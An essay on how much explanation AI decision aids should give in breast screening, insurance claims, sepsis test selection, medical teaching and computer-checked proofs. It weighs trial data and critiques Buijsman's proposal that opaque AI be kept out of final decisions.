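In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breasts) independently. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for more tests. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that added an AI system as a third reader for 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. The radiologists didn't see the AI's result, or each other's, during the first reading. Any of the three readers could send a woman's images to the discussion, so the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

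| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

If the AI had replaced the second radiologist, 11 more cancers would have been found, the difference between the 19 that only the AI flagged and the eight that only the second radiologist flagged.

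The first radiologist is better off without an explanation from the AI, because seeing one would make the two readings less independent. The radiologists in the discussion need one. They saw the AI's score and an outline around each suspicious area, so they knew where to look. The AI had marked the right place in all 19 cancers that it alone had flagged. With one radiologist and the AI as first readers, about 9% of women would go to discussion, so radiologists would have to read explanations only when at least one reader had found something.

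The trial did not compare discussions with and without the outlines. One radiologist and the AI flagged 21% more women than two radiologists did, but 4% fewer were recalled after discussion. The discussions therefore removed many false alarms, but they may also have dismissed some real cancers. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that when only the AI had flagged a woman, the radiologists in the discussion leaned towards dismissing the finding because two colleagues had seen nothing.

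When the AI finds nothing on a woman's scan, nobody reads an explanation, so the hospital depends on testing the system beforehand. Dembrower and colleagues excluded women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software for them.

In MASAI, a larger Swedish trial, radiologists saw the AI's findings from the start. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that about 106,000 women took part. The AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read a woman's mammograms, and the system marked suspicious areas. Compared with standard screening, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers.

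Over the next two years, doctors diagnosed 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other group. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the AI did not cause many more missed cancers. MASAI changed both the number of readers and what they saw, so it doesn't show whether the marks helped or whether independent readings would have worked better.

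### Insurance claims

Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI system scores every claim. The insurer pays high-scoring claims automatically and regularly checks those payments to keep the system accurate. The system cannot refuse a claim. Employees decide the remaining claims without AI advice, and they pay many of them.

People whose claims the insurer pays in full have nothing to contest, and the insurer bears the cost of a mistaken payment. Suppose it pays 8,000 claims automatically, and 80 of those payments are mistakes averaging $500, for a total of $40,000. Having employees read an explanation for every claim, at $6 each, would cost $48,000, so the insurer would lose money even if they caught every mistake.

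An employee who refuses an insurance claim can give the claimant true reasons. Schwarcz (2026), in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, argues that insurers also cause a procedural injury when they reduce or delay claims without meaningful human review or an adequate explanation. The insurer's system determines who waits for a review, so people who wait a long time may need an explanation too.

The system can also affect refusals indirectly. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 valid claims from each of two regions, and the system sends 100 from the first and 400 from the second to employees. If employees wrongly refuse 5% of the claims they see, five people in the first region and 20 in the second lose money they should have received. Each letter could truthfully give the employee's reasons without revealing that the system was four times as likely to send claims from the second region for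 review. The insurer could find this pattern by comparing results between regions, without explaining how the system scores a claim.

### Suggesting tests for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. The standard laboratory test, a blood culture, takes at least eight hours, so doctors often have to act before they can confirm the diagnosis. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with six clinicians whose hospital's records system calculated a sepsis risk score. All six ignored the score. It often arrived hours after they had begun treatment, false alarms were common, and a high score gave no guidance on what to do next. The software listed the factors behind each score, but only one of the six knew about the list.

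Zhang and colleagues then built SepsisLab, a prototype that suggests which missing laboratory tests would most reduce the uncertainty in its risk estimate. It fills in the missing results with many plausible values and measures how much the estimate varies. Suppose the estimates for a patient span 50 percentage points. If measuring lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during sepsis, would narrow that range to 20 points on average, and a white-cell count would narrow it only to 40, SepsisLab lists lactate first. The doctor can select a test and see its expected effect before ordering it.

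In a test on stored records, the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.79 without laboratory results, 0.89 with the 9.6% of results that SepsisLab's method selected, and 0.90 with all of them.

A suggested test needs less explanation than a diagnosis. The doctor should know what question the test would help answer, and SepsisLab shows this. The doctor can then interpret the result without the AI. A poor suggestion usually means an extra blood sample and some delay, although a delay can be dangerous in sepsis. The same six clinicians tried the prototype on ten sets of patient data and liked it, but that is no evidence that patients would do better.

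### Teaching

A student working through an old case may already have the right answer at the back of the book. An explanation then prevents no error in that case, so the rule gives it a negative value, but the benefit comes with later patients. If the student spends $10 worth of time on an explanation and as a result makes one fewer $1,000 error over the next 1,000 patients, the explanation is worth a net $990.

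Students need causal explanations that a working physician may not. Wallis and Shortliffe describe a MYCIN rule that recommends carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another kind of antibiotic. The rule omits the fact that the two drugs strengthen each other's effect in serious *Pseudomonas* infections. An experienced physician probably knows this, but a student might think the second drug is only a backup and leave it out.

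Students also need the strategy explained, such as why a doctor asks a general question before a specific one, because they will have to choose the questions themselves. Clancey's tutoring program GUIDON taught from MYCIN's rules and patient cases, but he had to add separate rules about how to teach. The program placed each student at one of four levels, from beginner to expert.

Kass and Finin add that a good answer depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind. In a story they retell, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. His answer explains why he robs banks instead of other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robs at all.

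Medical questions can be just as ambiguous. A student who asks why MYCIN suspects *E. coli* in a patient on steroids may be comparing it with the usual causes of meningitis or with *Pseudomonas*. The effect of steroids on the immune system explains the first comparison but not the second, because MYCIN's steroids rule supports both bacteria. Kass and Finin propose that a program infer its users' beliefs from what they say in conversation. A tutor that did this could tell which comparison a student was making, which it could not learn from a rating of the student's expertise.

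### Proofs that a computer has checked

Lean is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its language. If an AI system writes a proof that Lean accepts, the proof's correctness is settled, and an explanation can't make it more accurate. People who only want to use the theorem need to read its formal statement to see exactly what it covers, but they don't need to read the proof.

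Mathematicians may still want to understand why the theorem is true. To take a much simpler problem, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time gives 5,050. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives the same total, because it makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Both methods prove the total, but the pairs also show how to add the numbers up to 1,000, as 500 × 1,001. A mathematician who studies a long proof is often looking for an idea like this that will work on other problems.

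Like a perfect rule trace, a proof in Lean contains every step but need not reveal the plan behind them. Kass and Finin follow the philosopher Peter Achinstein in holding that believing an answer is correct is only part of understanding it. A person also has to recognise what kind of answer it is and how it bears on the question. Lean gives mathematicians a reason to believe an answer is correct, but they need a person or an AI system to explain the rest.

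### The uses compared

| Use | Reader | Level of explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision alerts | Pilots | A clear instruction during the alert; how the system works in training | They have seconds to act |
| AI reader in breast screening | Radiologists deciding whom to recall | A score and the location of each suspicious area | They can examine the place themselves |
| Claims that an insurer pays automatically | The insurer's auditors | None for each claim; error and review rates for different groups | Mistakes are cheap, and nobody contests full payment |
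| Claims that an employee refuses | The claimant | The facts and the policy terms behind the refusal | The claimant may contest it |
| Suggested sepsis tests | The doctor | What each test would help to settle | The doctor can interpret the result |
| Teaching | The student | Strategy and causes | The student will face new cases alone |
| Computer-checked proofs | Mathematicians | The formal statement to use the theorem; the main ideas to build on it | Correctness is settled, but understanding may help with other problems |

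The worst error in the table is a mid-air collision, yet pilots get the least explanation at the moment of decision. High stakes therefore call for a deep explanation only when the person reading it has time to use it.

### Roles in which a person can explain the decision

Buijsman uses the cases from breast screening, insurance and sepsis to argue against using opaque systems whose output is the same as the final decision or closely related to it, such as a diagnosis that a doctor only has to approve. He would allow them in other roles, even where the stakes are high, if a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. He thinks this would satisfy both people who care mainly about results and those who believe decision-makers owe people reasons.

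The proposal's major advantage is that nobody has to extract true reasons from a black box, which existing methods do poorly. An insurance employee who refused a claim without AI advice can explain the refusal the way employees did before the insurer had the system.

However, two of Buijsman's examples fit the proposal less well than he suggests. The sepsis system, SepsisLab, also displays a risk score, for now and for the next four hours, and colours high-risk patients red. Buijsman writes that it gives no direct recommendation on whether a patient has sepsis, but a doctor who sees red may read the test results already expecting it. In the other example, when the AI or the radiologist flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her images before any further testing, with the AI's score and outlines available. Buijsman writes that every flagged woman went for further testing.

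The breast-screening trial also suggests that Buijsman has chosen the wrong test for an acceptable AI role. The AI and the first radiologist both judge whether the images look suspicious, so they produce the same kind of output. This does no harm because the radiologist answers without seeing the AI's result. It matters more that the person judges independently than that the AI answers a different question.

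Advice that leaves more of the decision to the user does not always lead to better decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 228 critical-care physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with complex sepsis. A panel of five specialists had rated the possible treatments beforehand. Each physician received one of three kinds of AI advice, and decided one case without any.

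| What the physicians saw | Decisions that were optimal | Expected share if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw only what to avoid. Physicians who saw a single recommendation also did far better than the recommendations. When a recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment close to it, for instance by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the drugs. Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendation prompted the physicians to reconsider the case, while the lists took more effort to understand.

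Buijsman could fairly reply that a list of treatments, unlike a suggested blood test, is still close to the final decision. The experiment did not include suggested tests. The researchers also chose difficult cases in which the AI was often wrong, so the result may not hold for better advice. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that people think more carefully when a system is less direct.

AI can also shape a decision without appearing in the explanation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) had 25 physicians think aloud about sepsis cases while using several kinds of AI information, such as unusual features of the case or what other doctors had done. These influenced the physicians' reasoning in different ways, for example by prompting them to consider an alternative, even when the AI gave no verdict to accept or reject.

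A system that suggests tests can likewise affect a diagnosis through the tests it leaves out. If it omits the test that would have revealed a patient's illness, and the doctor doesn't think of it either, the doctor can justify the diagnosis from the available results and still be wrong. Buijsman acknowledges that his proposal assumes clinicians will stay good at deciding which tests a patient needs. A hospital could check that assumption by having doctors choose tests for some patients before seeing the system's list.

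Keeping the final decision with a person can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a system would diagnose 90% of patients correctly, while doctors who see only its suggested tests would diagnose 80% correctly. Leaving the diagnosis to the doctors would mean 100 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Buijsman accepts that results alone would favour the opaque system. To defend leaving the diagnosis to doctors, he would have to argue that patients are owed an explanation, but many patients might prefer the correct diagnosis.

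The proposal is more convincing for refusals of insurance, loans and benefits. The person affected may want to contest a refusal, and an organisation that automates only its approvals can afford to have an employee decide each of the remaining cases. Before a hospital restricts a diagnostic system in the same way, it should measure how many correct diagnoses it would lose.
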